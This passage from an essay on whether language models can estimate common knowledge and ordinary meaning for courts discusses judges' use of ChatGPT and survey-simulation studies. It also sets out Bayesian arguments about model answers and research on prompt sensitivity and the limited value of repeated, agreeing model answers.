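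In the last study, a contract's small print imposed a fee that the company had said it did not charge. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and rated it low for fairness. All eight models ranked enforceability, consent and fairness in the same order. The legally trained people in the original study did too, so the order alone cannot show whether a model has learned public attitudes or legal ones. Five models gave ratings closer in size to the public's and three gave ratings closer to those of the legally trained group, but chance could easily produce that split.

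Arbel's design makes it hard for a model to tailor its answers to the researcher's expectations, but it does not rule out memorisation. The original studies appeared in law reviews in 2020 and 2021 and may have been in the models' training data. Arbel argues that memorising a verdict would not give a model the scores from another session run under different conditions. A model could still have learned the overall finding, for instance that people care more about common practice than about cost. The number of decisions also overstates the evidence, because thousands of answers from eight models are not all independent.

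Even so, the results fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to ordinary people than how much it matters. A lawyer might use one to find out which details of a story are likely to sway a jury, but it would be a poor way to find out whether 60% or 90% of jurors would be swayed.

### Describing a group and imitating its members

Many researchers give a model the profiles of real people, ask how each would answer, and add up the results. This method is tempting because the results look like those of a survey. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested three models on 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey. They gave the models each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party, and asked them to predict that person's views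 on vaccines.

Among the real participants, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was about right on average, but it gave the same answer for 63% of people. The three models predicted a neutral answer for only 0%, 5% and 1% of people, respectively. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude's average error on the five-step scale was 1.6 steps for Republicans and 0.6 for Democrats.

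Depending on which of these models a reader consulted, they could have concluded that nobody doubts vaccines or that a third of Americans do. Improving the predictions for individuals did not reliably make the overall distribution of answers more accurate. On federal oversight of vaccines, a formal, survey-style prompt raised Claude's agreement with individual answers, but its overall distribution moved further from the real one.

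Sensible guesses about individuals can still add up to a wrong estimate for the group. Suppose 100 people have identical profiles and 70 of them accept a claim. The best guess for each person is that they accept it, which is right for 70 of them, but together the guesses imply that 100% accept it. A model asked for the percentage could answer 70%, but a model asked to play each person in turn can't determine from the profiles which 30 should disagree.

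Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found this effect in a survey of Lithuanian employees about their work. They tested 14 systems that return a probability for every point on a rating scale. Averaging those probabilities came much closer to the real distribution of answers than rounding each simulated employee's result to one answer. Personal details were also little help in predicting individual answers, since a statistical model trained on real employees' profiles predicted individuals only 1% better than the overall frequencies did. The researchers also tested 47 ordinary language models and found that newer releases were no better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release did clearly worse than an earlier one.

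Simulated people's opinions on different issues can also be too closely linked. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated Americans as among real ones. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated opinions as in real ones. Making the answers more random weakened the correlations, but mostly because the same simulated person then gave different answers when asked twice.

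*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models for a distribution of survey answers with sampling individual answers from them. Across three surveys and five leading models, the stated distributions scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, while those built from sampled answers scored 64. The researchers took only five samples each time, too few to represent most distributions well, so the gap exaggerates the advantage of asking directly. But Bang, Kim and Min cite earlier work by Meister and colleagues that also found models better at describing groups than at simulating them. Bang and colleagues also found that a panel of sixteen simulated people did not consistently beat a direct request for percentages.

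As with the weekly poll, real answers improved the predictions. Kambhatla and colleagues used survey results to learn how a model's percentages typically went wrong and then corrected them. Both methods then scored about 85, and as few as one to ten real distributions could be enough to make the correction.

The survey questions that Bang and colleagues used concerned national populations and groups within them, so a good result does not show that a model can estimate what share of experts, such as cardiologists, accept a claim. Experts publish more of what they think than most people do, which might help, but they have little reason to write down what all their colleagues take for granted. Some evidence suggests that imitation fails with experts too. Bang, Kim and Min cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too closely correlated.

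### Which statements models judge well

Models do best on plain facts, especially facts about the physical world. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, 31 of the 35 models scored higher on statements that raters classed as facts than on opinions. Mixtral-8x22B scored 86% on facts and 80% on opinions, with a similar gap between physical and social subjects. Models can do this without any special grasp of what people know, because people agree more about facts, and a large majority is easier to predict than a narrow one. Still, courts usually mean facts of this kind when they refer to common knowledge.

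Language models can reject everyday generalisations even when they are obvious. In some runs GPT-4o disagreed with "People open a window when they feel hot", on the grounds that people might use a fan or air conditioning instead. Most people would take the sentence as a remark about what people tend to do, but the model treated it as a rule with no exceptions.

Models also predict Americans' views of everyday manners well, with some strange exceptions. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9, whereas the people Strimling and colleagues surveyed rated it at 7.7. The model rated reading in church at 2.7 and the participants rated it at 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of prayer books.

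Estimates are worse for places that contribute less online text. On surveys of Africa and Latin America and on a collection of questions from around the world, the best model in the study by Bang and colleagues was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which drew on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, found that models made those societies look more alike than they are and got some of the differences wrong. The regional Indian customs discussed earlier would probably be even harder to estimate.

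By these standards, models should be relatively good at predicting what people believe about the danger to a dog in a hot car, because it is a physical fact and the public in question is American. If a current model told a judge that most adults in Washington recognise the danger, that answer would deserve some weight. A claim that 95% of them do would deserve much less, because the tests don't show that models can tell 95% from 85%. Beliefs about dogs' coats would be harder to estimate, because the popular view may differ from the truth.

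## Whether a correct answer shows that people know it

Most of the studies above asked models about people. Judge Deahl instead asked ChatGPT about a dog, then inferred from its answer what people know. In his dissent, he treated the truth of a claim as some evidence that it is common knowledge, and its falsity as strong evidence that it isn't.

A false claim is, by definition, not common knowledge. It is harder to judge how strongly a claim's truth suggests that people know it, because that depends on how many true claims are obscure. A model's "yes" is weaker evidence that people know a claim the more often the model also answers correctly about obscure ones.

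### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of each effect. It updates the odds on a hypothesis according to how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is right:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if right ÷ chance of the evidence if wrong)

The figures in this example are invented. A judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a claim is commonly known. If it is not, it is equally likely to be an obscure truth, such as niobium's place in the periodic table, or a falsehood. When the judge asks whether such claims are true, the model answers "yes" to 98% of the commonly known ones, 90% of the obscure truths and 5% of the falsehoods. For 10,000 claims, that gives:

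| | Commonly known | Obscure truth | Falsehood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Model answers "yes" | 4,900 | 2,250 | 125 | 7,275 |
| Model answers "no" | 100 | 250 | 2,375 | 2,725 |

Of the 7,275 claims that get a yes, 4,900 are commonly known, so a yes raises the probability that a claim is commonly known from 50% to about 67%. A no lowers it to about 4%. Deahl was therefore right that both answers are evidence and that a no is much stronger evidence.

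However, the model's yes helps almost entirely by ruling out false claims. If the judge learned from a veterinary textbook that the claim was true, that alone would raise the probability that it is commonly known to 67%, because 5,000 of the 7,500 true claims are commonly known. Asking the model as well would raise it only to 69%. If the judge knows that a claim is true but thinks it has a 50% chance of being commonly known, a yes raises that chance to about 52%.

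How much an answer shows also depends on how confident the judge already was, and judges tend to ask about claims that already seem obvious to them. If a judge starts out 90% confident that a claim is common knowledge, with the remaining 10% split evenly as before, a yes raises that to 95% and a no lowers it to 26%. A no should worry that judge, but it doesn't settle the matter. Deahl accepted in his dissent that people can be mistaken about what is common knowledge and that evidence should be able to change a factfinder's mind.

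### Why a better model's yes means less

Changing only the share of obscure truths that get a yes shows what happens as a model learns more:

| Obscure truths that get a yes | Commonly known, after a yes | Commonly known, after a yes, if known to be true and starting from 50% | Commonly known, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81% | 71% | 3% |
| 90% | 67% | 52% | 4% |
| 98% | 66% | 50% | 4% |

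In the last row, the model does equally well on obscure truths and on things everybody knows, so the judge can infer from a "yes" only that the claim is probably true, not that the public knows it. A "no" is still useful to the judge in every row.

Current models are near the bottom of this table for many subjects. One reason, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), is that a model can sometimes memorise a training example after seeing it only a few times, far fewer than a person would need.

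A stranger's correct answer can be better evidence that a fact is commonly known than a model's. Suppose that 90% of people know a typical commonly known fact and 10% know a typical obscure one. If a randomly chosen bus passenger could name niobium as the forty-first element, the probability that this fact is commonly known would rise from 50% to 90%. ChatGPT's correct answer would raise it only to 52%.

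*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 97.1% of the easy questions and 95.2% of the difficult ones in Japan's 2025 national medical exam, where "easy" means easy for people with medical training. If a question is equally likely to come from either group, the probability that it is easy is still about 50% after GPT-5 answers it correctly.

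Other tests show a larger difference. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, GPT-5 Instant's accuracy fell from 98.9% on the easiest questions in a German medical exam to 78.1% on the hardest. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* found that models were right 87% of the time on questions that at least half of the human candidates got right, and 66% of the time on the rest. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 20 of the tasks people did best on and 13 of the 20 they did worst on. By the same calculation, a correct answer raises the probability that a question is easy from 50% to between 56% and 61%. A wrong answer is more informative, and in the German exam it would cut the probability to 5%.

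The invented 98% is too high for smaller models on everyday subjects. The 30 open-weight models that Mosolova and Seddah tested averaged only 42% on questions about food and 56% on sport, with each decade weighted equally. If a model recognised 60% of widely known facts about popular culture but 90% of obscure facts from encyclopedias, its yes would be evidence against common knowledge. It would lower the probability that a true claim is widely known from 50% to 40%.

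### What guessing adds

A model may also guess when it does not know the answer. In the invented example, if guessing raised the share of falsehoods that get a yes from 5% to 25%, the chance that a claim that got a yes was commonly known would fall only from 67% to 63%. The obscure truths that the model gets right are a bigger problem. A model that declines to guess is a safer source of facts about the world, but its failure to answer does not show that the public doesn't know the answer either. Most of the models Mosolova and Seddah tested could not identify the pin from *The Hunger Games*, though millions of people could.

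### Whether models can tell what people find hard

A model that knows nearly everything might still be able to judge how many people know a given fact. Education researchers have tested a similar skill, estimating how hard a question is, because examiners would like to know this without first trying the question out on students. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's order of difficulty matches the order from students' results and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

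Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from an English reading test, two parts of the SAT (an American college admission test) and the US medical licensing exam. The models saw the correct answers and estimated how hard each question was for students. The average correlation between estimated and actual difficulty was 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and lowest for medicine, at 0.13, which is discouraging for estimating the difficulty of factual questions. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The stronger models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale, and their rankings agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

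The researchers also had the models take the tests. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Li and colleagues call this the "curse of knowledge". The models could not predict their own failures well either. A model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only about 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

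Li and colleagues add that models' mistakes match how hard people find the questions even less well than the models' difficulty ratings do. Their figures support this only for the models that rate difficulty better. In medicine both correlations are about 0.13 on average, and in mathematics they are 0.39 and 0.41.

GPT-5.4 made the same kind of error in a study of 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label questions easy, medium or hard and checked 217 of the labels against the known difficulty. GPT-5.4 labelled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones easy, and it labelled only 3 of the 65 hard questions hard. GPT-4.1, at its best setting, correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions. More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which labelled 50% of the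 questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 40% with the most.

GPT-5.4's rank correlation was nevertheless 0.40, so its estimates partly captured which questions were harder. Its main error was in the level of difficulty. The ranking may be enough for an examiner choosing between two questions, but a court has to decide whether most people know a fact, and a ranking only shows whether more people know it than know another fact.

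The most recent of these studies has more encouraging results on whether models can rank questions by difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rate the difficulty of questions from the medical licensing exam and a similar exam for physician assistants on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a rank correlation with the real difficulty of 0.44 for the medical exam and 0.49 for the physician assistant exam. The medical questions were a subset of those Li and colleagues used, on which GPT-5 had scored 0.36. Memorisation cannot easily explain the result for the physician assistant exam, because its difficulty figures were not public.

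Comparing questions in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time. Google's Gemma 4 picked the harder of two questions about 64% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the difference in difficulty was largest. Combining its choices into a ranking gave correlations of 0.42 and 0.44, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its separate ratings. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most models about 95% of the benefit.

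Xiong and colleagues also tried to infer difficulty from how models answered the questions. The strongest models were often not the most useful for this. On the medical licensing exam, the probability a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with difficulty of 0.33 for the mid-sized Mistral Small and 0.02 for the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers suggest that when a model gets nearly everything right, its results vary too little to show which questions are hard. The last row of the table above shows the same effect. Asking a model how confident it is may not help, since *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* found no significant link between a model's confidence and how hard people found the question.

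These studies probably make models look worse at judging common knowledge than they are. Exam questions are meant to distinguish between people who have studied the same subject, whereas a court would usually want to distinguish what nearly everyone knows from what hardly anyone does. Gemma's better results on widely separated pairs suggest that the court's task is easier. But a model might still estimate that 95% of people know a fact when only 70% do.

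### Playing someone who does not know

Even when told to answer as an ordinary person would, a language model may answer more accurately than most people could. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), most of the people simulated by newer GPT models gave exactly the right figure for quantities such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Older models did not do this, and the researchers suspected that post-training for truthfulness was responsible. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulated versions of real consumers also showed an unrealistically good knowledge of the definitions of fees.

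When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. But a similar instruction improved GPT-5's estimates of question difficulty in a study by Wang and colleagues, raising the share of questions it labelled correctly from 38% to 49%. GPT-5 may have taken the student's point of view, or the instruction may have pushed all its estimates towards "hard", offsetting its usual tendency to rate questions as too easy.

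A model's answers can also reflect information that the model denies having. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models played people who had never heard of various obscure products, ingredients and organisations. For each real item, the researchers invented a similar-sounding one, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the supplement psyllium husk. When the researchers checked two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know the real items. Yet across all five models, the simulated people rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

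For household chemicals, the real items' reputations seem to have affected the simulated people's answers. They rated items with a good record 0.29 points above their invented partners and items with a bad record 0.57 points below theirs. Real names may sound more trustworthy than invented ones, but that would not explain the lower ratings for items with a bad record. Lee and colleagues did not give the same task to real people who had never heard of the items, so the size of the error is uncertain.

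*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes adding a second model to estimate the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact. The system would then let the simulated person use the fact with that probability. This might produce more realistic characters, but a judge would want the estimates themselves, and someone would still have to show that they were accurate.

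### People misjudge what others know too

In a 1989 paper, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used the phrase "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty better-informed people have in predicting the judgments of less-informed people. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson later argued that people estimate what others know by starting from what they know themselves, and often adjust too little for the differences.

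Deahl noticed that this could apply to him. He grew up in Arizona and admitted in a footnote to "more frequent, vivid, and painful experiences" of hot cars than most people.

A person's own knowledge is a more reasonable starting point for judging what is commonly known than a model's correct answers are. A person is a member of the public, so what she knows is a sample of one from what the public knows. A judge is a less typical member, but she can remember not knowing the law and has relatives who still don't. A model's correct answers are not a sample of what any population knows, so they are a much weaker guide to what people know.

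People sometimes underestimate how much they share with others. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, note that most people support climate action but widely underestimate how many others do. Models predicted these mistaken estimates to within about five percentage points on average, so they can reproduce at least one kind of human misjudgment when asked about it directly.

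A fair test of a model should therefore compare it with a judge's unaided guess as well as with a survey. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) compared methods based on language models with three professors in estimating what percentage of students would correctly answer true-or-false questions about machine learning. The model-based methods did better, especially when the researchers trained a predictor on the models' uncertainty and a small number of questions with known results. However, three professors are a small sample, and they were estimating the knowledge of students, not the public.

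### A direct test

Researchers can find out whether models recognise common knowledge by testing them on facts for which surveys have already measured how many people know them. *Challenges in Affecting U.S. Attitudes Towards Space Science* cites an American survey in which 93% of adults knew that smoking causes lung cancer, but only 11% could explain in their own words what a molecule is. In *Evaluating Astronomy Literacy of the General Public* (2013), 93% of participants correctly answered that scientists can calculate the age of the Earth, but only 58% knew that they can calculate the age of the universe. A current model would presumably get all four right, so its answers would not show how widely each fact is known.

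Researchers could ask a model three questions about each fact, in separate chats: the factual question itself, whether most adults in the surveyed population could answer it, and what percentage could. They could then keep only the facts that the model got right. If its percentages still followed the survey results, that would show that the model could tell widely known truths from obscure ones. Adding some popular misconceptions would test whether it could also tell what people know from what they merely believe. A panel of judges could make the same estimates for comparison.

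The questions would have to be recent or unpublished, so that the model could not have memorised the results. The format also matters, because more people can pick out a right answer than can produce one, and some pick it by luck. If 59% of people choose the right answer from four options, and everyone who does not know it guesses at random, only about 45% know it.

The 59% figure comes from a representative sample of 1,134 Germans who took a short general-knowledge test. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) used the same twelve questions with a new group of participants and came closer than any other study to running the direct test. The new participants averaged 63%, and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 81% after further training. The researchers also used texts linked to each participant to predict which questions that person would get right, but these predictions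 were less accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

This task was harder than estimating a national percentage, and the model was tiny by current standards. Larger models have also had trouble estimating what individuals know. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) had seven models estimate employees' expertise from their workplace chat messages. The estimates differed from the employees' own ratings by an average of 21 to 33 points out of 100, although people's ratings of their own knowledge are not very reliable either.

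Nobody seems to have run the full test on a leading model, with a representative sample of the public and facts that the model gets right. It would take little work, since the survey questions already exist and a model could answer a few hundred of them in minutes. Until someone does, a judge who gets a correct answer from ChatGPT has learned very little about whether the jury knows it too.

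## What repeated and matching answers show

A judge with no survey to consult can ask a model the same question again, or ask a second model, and see whether the answers match. Deahl's clerks repeated his question in *Ross*, and Judge Kevin Newsom had already gone further in two cases about the meaning of words. Matching answers are reassuring, but how much they prove depends on why they match.

### Judge Newsom's thirty answers

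In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case about an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" without defining it. James Snell had dug a pit, lined it with a retaining wall and installed a trampoline with a wooden border. After a child was hurt, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim. The court ruled for the insurer because Snell's application for the policy had denied that he did any work on recreational or playground equipment, so it didn't need to decide what "landscaping" meant. Judge Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about the meaning of "landscaping".

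Dictionaries had left Newsom unsure whether landscaping has to involve plants or improve how a place looks. One of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the "ordinary meaning" of landscaping, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's definition mentioned paths, fences and water features as well as plants, and its answer about the trampoline began with "Yes". Google's Bard gave a similar definition but said the trampoline question depended on how broadly one defined the word. Newsom reported one answer from each chatbot to each question.

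He took the answers seriously mainly because of the training text. One version of GPT-3.5 was trained on more than 400 billion words, which he understood to range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. The ordinary meaning of a word is how people ordinarily use it, so he expected a system that predicts words from so much of their writing to reflect that meaning. He added that models take account of context and cost little, and that a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary to another. He thought polling the public was "wildly impractical" for courts. He acknowledged that models make things up and miss speech that never reaches the internet, and he recommended trying several wordings and several models.

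He returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the same court's opinion in that case, which involved a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter for about a minute, apparently without touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Earlier decisions required the court to apply the increase, although all three judges thought those decisions were wrong.

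Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, which described physical force and devices such as handcuffs. Claude gave a similar answer, but its wording changed slightly when he repeated the question, which he said "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". He then put the question ten times each to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, opening a new chat each time. The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but he found that they shared a "common core", the use of tangible force through bodily contact or some object. This matched the dictionary definitions of the two separate words.

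Newsom came to see the small variations in the models' answers as a point in their favour. He argued that if you asked people in the street what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also differ in detail but share a core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning.

The answers in the appendix to Newsom's concurrence, published with Rosenbaum's opinion, are worded more alike than strangers' answers to a street survey would be. All ten of Claude's answers open with the words "The ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained' typically refers to", and Gemini's first four open with the same nineteen-word sentence. The answers also agree less on substance than Newsom's summary suggests. Four of Claude's ten list blocking someone's path, which requires neither contact nor a device, and that difference could decide a case about a cornered victim.

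### Ten answers are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten people who have never met each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and all ten answer yes to the same question. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If instead one of those people answers yes ten times, the odds are only 7 to 3.

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who study legal language, point out that the variation in a model's repeated answers resembles "responses from a single person who is repeatedly asked the same question", not the differences between members of a population. In *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, they argue that judges would do better to use searchable collections of real text, where they can see how people have used a word.

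Repeating a question to a model adds little information if most of the model's error comes from what it has learned. When a model estimates what share of the public knows various things, its errors, measured against surveys, have two parts. One comes from what the model has learned and is the same every time anyone asks a given question. The other comes from the random choice of words and changes from one reply to the next. If the first part has a variance of 9 across questions and the second a variance of 1, a single answer has a total error variance of 10. Averaging ten answers to the same question cuts the random part to 0.1 but leaves the 9 unchanged, for a total of 9.1. The ten answers therefore give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones (10 ÷ 9.1).

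The general formula uses the correlation r between the errors of any two answers, which is the shared part of the variance divided by the total (here 0.9):

n answers are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent answers

| Correlation r | Worth of 10 answers | Worth of 30 answers | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
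| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.9, a judge who asked the model a million times would have barely more evidence about the public than one who asked once, though she would know very precisely how the model answers.

Asking different models helps more, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the error variance is shared by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they learned from similar text. Another 40% is specific to each model, and 10% is random. Ten answers from each of the three would be worth 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4/3 + 0.1/30), or about 1.57 independent answers. A single answer from each would be worth 1.5, so Newsom's other twenty-seven answers would have added very little.

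A model's answer can still be worth more than one person's, because it can hold information from many people. Bang and colleagues found that the percentages models stated on new polls were as accurate as samples of 7 to 49 respondents. The formula counts model answers, so if one answer is worth 20 respondents, ten answers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 22 respondents, while ten independent answers would be worth 200. The actual correlation for questions about common knowledge is unknown, and estimating it would require the same survey data needed to measure how good a single answer is.

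Consistency also depends partly on a setting called "temperature", which developers can adjust to control how much randomness goes into choosing each word. One of Newsom's clerks set it to zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply every time. That setting makes replies more consistent than the usual one does, but it adds no information about the public to the model.

### Small changes that reverse an answer

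Newsom varied the model but kept his wording the same. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in early 2026, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that anyone who uses a model to interpret legal language must show that the method gives stable results when irrelevant details change (the "reliability gap") and that it measures what its users think it measures (the "epistemic gap").

Grimmelman and colleagues demonstrated the reliability gap on *Snell* itself. When they put Newsom's two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 again, it defined landscaping much as it had for him but gave the opposite answer about the trampoline, calling it "not typically considered landscaping". A chatbot writes its second reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so chance differences in the first reply can affect the second. They inspected the probabilities and found that if the first answer ended its list of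 examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as to exclude it. If the first answer used the word "typically", the chance of excluding the trampoline also changed sharply. Two definitions that a judge would treat as equivalent therefore led to different results for the insurer.

Opening a new chat for every question, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, removes this problem, and asking many times shows how often each answer comes up. But repetition cannot show which model or wording to use, and these can matter just as much. Another example concerns a prenuptial agreement. A wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing ended the marriage under the agreement. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI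 later withdrew that model, and the replacement it recommended favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1 when given the same prompt. The replacement's preference also changed with the grammar, from "first" when completing "the ___ filing" to "second" when completing "the date of the ___ filing".

Waldon and colleagues tried to make chatbots give biased judgments of ordinary meaning, and found that extremely subtle changes to a prompt could produce opposite results. They warn that a judge could make such a change without noticing, which they call "prejudiced prompting". They tested only two legal scenarios, so their results show that reversals happen but not how common they are.

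Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger test with 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his satellite navigation system. The researchers asked whether the policy covered the loss, given how ordinary English speakers would understand "accessory". They wrote nine versions of the question for each story. Some swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the loss was *not* covered, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered the same two options in opposite orders. That made 1,242 questions for each of 15 models, which were GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models.

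Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American native speakers of English who had judged the same stories in an earlier study. They report that small changes in format could lead to "wildly different conclusions", and that the models' judgments correlated at best moderately with people's. Some models matched people reasonably well on certain versions of the question but not on others. A judge who happened to choose a good wording would therefore get a useful answer, but would have no way of knowing that it was useful.

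Some of these versions would confuse people too. "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" takes most readers a moment, and the human participants weren't asked anything like it, so the comparison doesn't show how consistent their answers would have been. The models also had to answer in a fixed format, and none of them is recent as of late 2026. Still, swapping the order of two options should make no difference to anyone who has understood the question. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Such a poll would have a large margin of error, about ten percentage points, but the people who ran it would know its size.

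### Agreement for the wrong reason

A method can give the same reading every time and still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelman and colleagues give the example of asking cereal buyers for the surface temperature of the sun. A large, careful survey would produce a very stable number, but it would describe what the shoppers believe, not the sun. A judge asking about common knowledge has the reverse problem, because she needs to know what the shoppers believe.

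Models can also agree because they share a bias. When Grimmelman and colleagues turned the divorce question into a multiple-choice one, nearly every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever filing date it contained. A judge comparing the two companies' models would have found that they agreed and might have mistaken this for independent confirmation. Models can also favor certain numbers. Given a blank rating out of 100 and nothing to rate, GPT-3.5 filled in 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60 about 45% of the time. A model that keeps answering that 90% of people know something may be doing so partly because it tends to write "90".

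Chatbots can also agree because they share a source. Sandgrund (2026), in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, mentions a scientist who made up a disease called "bixonimania" and posted two fake papers about it online. Several chatbots then treated it as real. Anyone who checked one chatbot against another could have found that they agreed only because both relied on the same two papers.

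Newsom's argument from the amount of training text doesn't rule any of this out. Grimmelman and colleagues reply that one could play the same text aloud to a tortoise without making it an authority on English. The comparison is a little unfair, since models, unlike tortoises, plainly learn a great deal from text. But they are right that only testing can show what a given model has learned and how well it answers a given kind of question.

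Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how far a model's agreement with itself predicts that it is correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put hard questions to three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question, for a total of 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question, and others from a mathematics competition. One of the comparisons also asked a model to reason step by step. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, where "strong agreement" means that at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same:

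| Model | Most common answer correct, all questions | Questions with strong agreement | Most common answer correct, given strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least useful sign that an answer was correct. Strong agreement raised the chance of a correct answer only from 48% to 52%. When its answers were more mixed, it was right about a third of the time. Disagreement was therefore stronger evidence of a wrong answer than agreement was of a correct one, much as a "no" in Deahl's test is more informative to a judge than a "yes".

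GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions for every participant who ran them, even though participants wrote their own prompts. This is a sign that many of the errors came from the model rather than the prompts' wording, although each question had only two or three participants on average. Ding notes that the narrowing effect of post-training would fit this pattern, but does not identify the cause. A smaller check with three Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence. Claude and GPT models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least among the smaller models.

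GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the leading models now answer most questions of this kind correctly, so a repeat of the audit would probably find fewer confident errors. The questions were also very far from common knowledge. But the problem is likely to persist wherever a model is often wrong, and the earlier studies suggest that models are often wrong when they estimate how many people know a fact.

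### Consistency on questions people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and other Google researchers published in November 2026, is closer to the subject. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from ones that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

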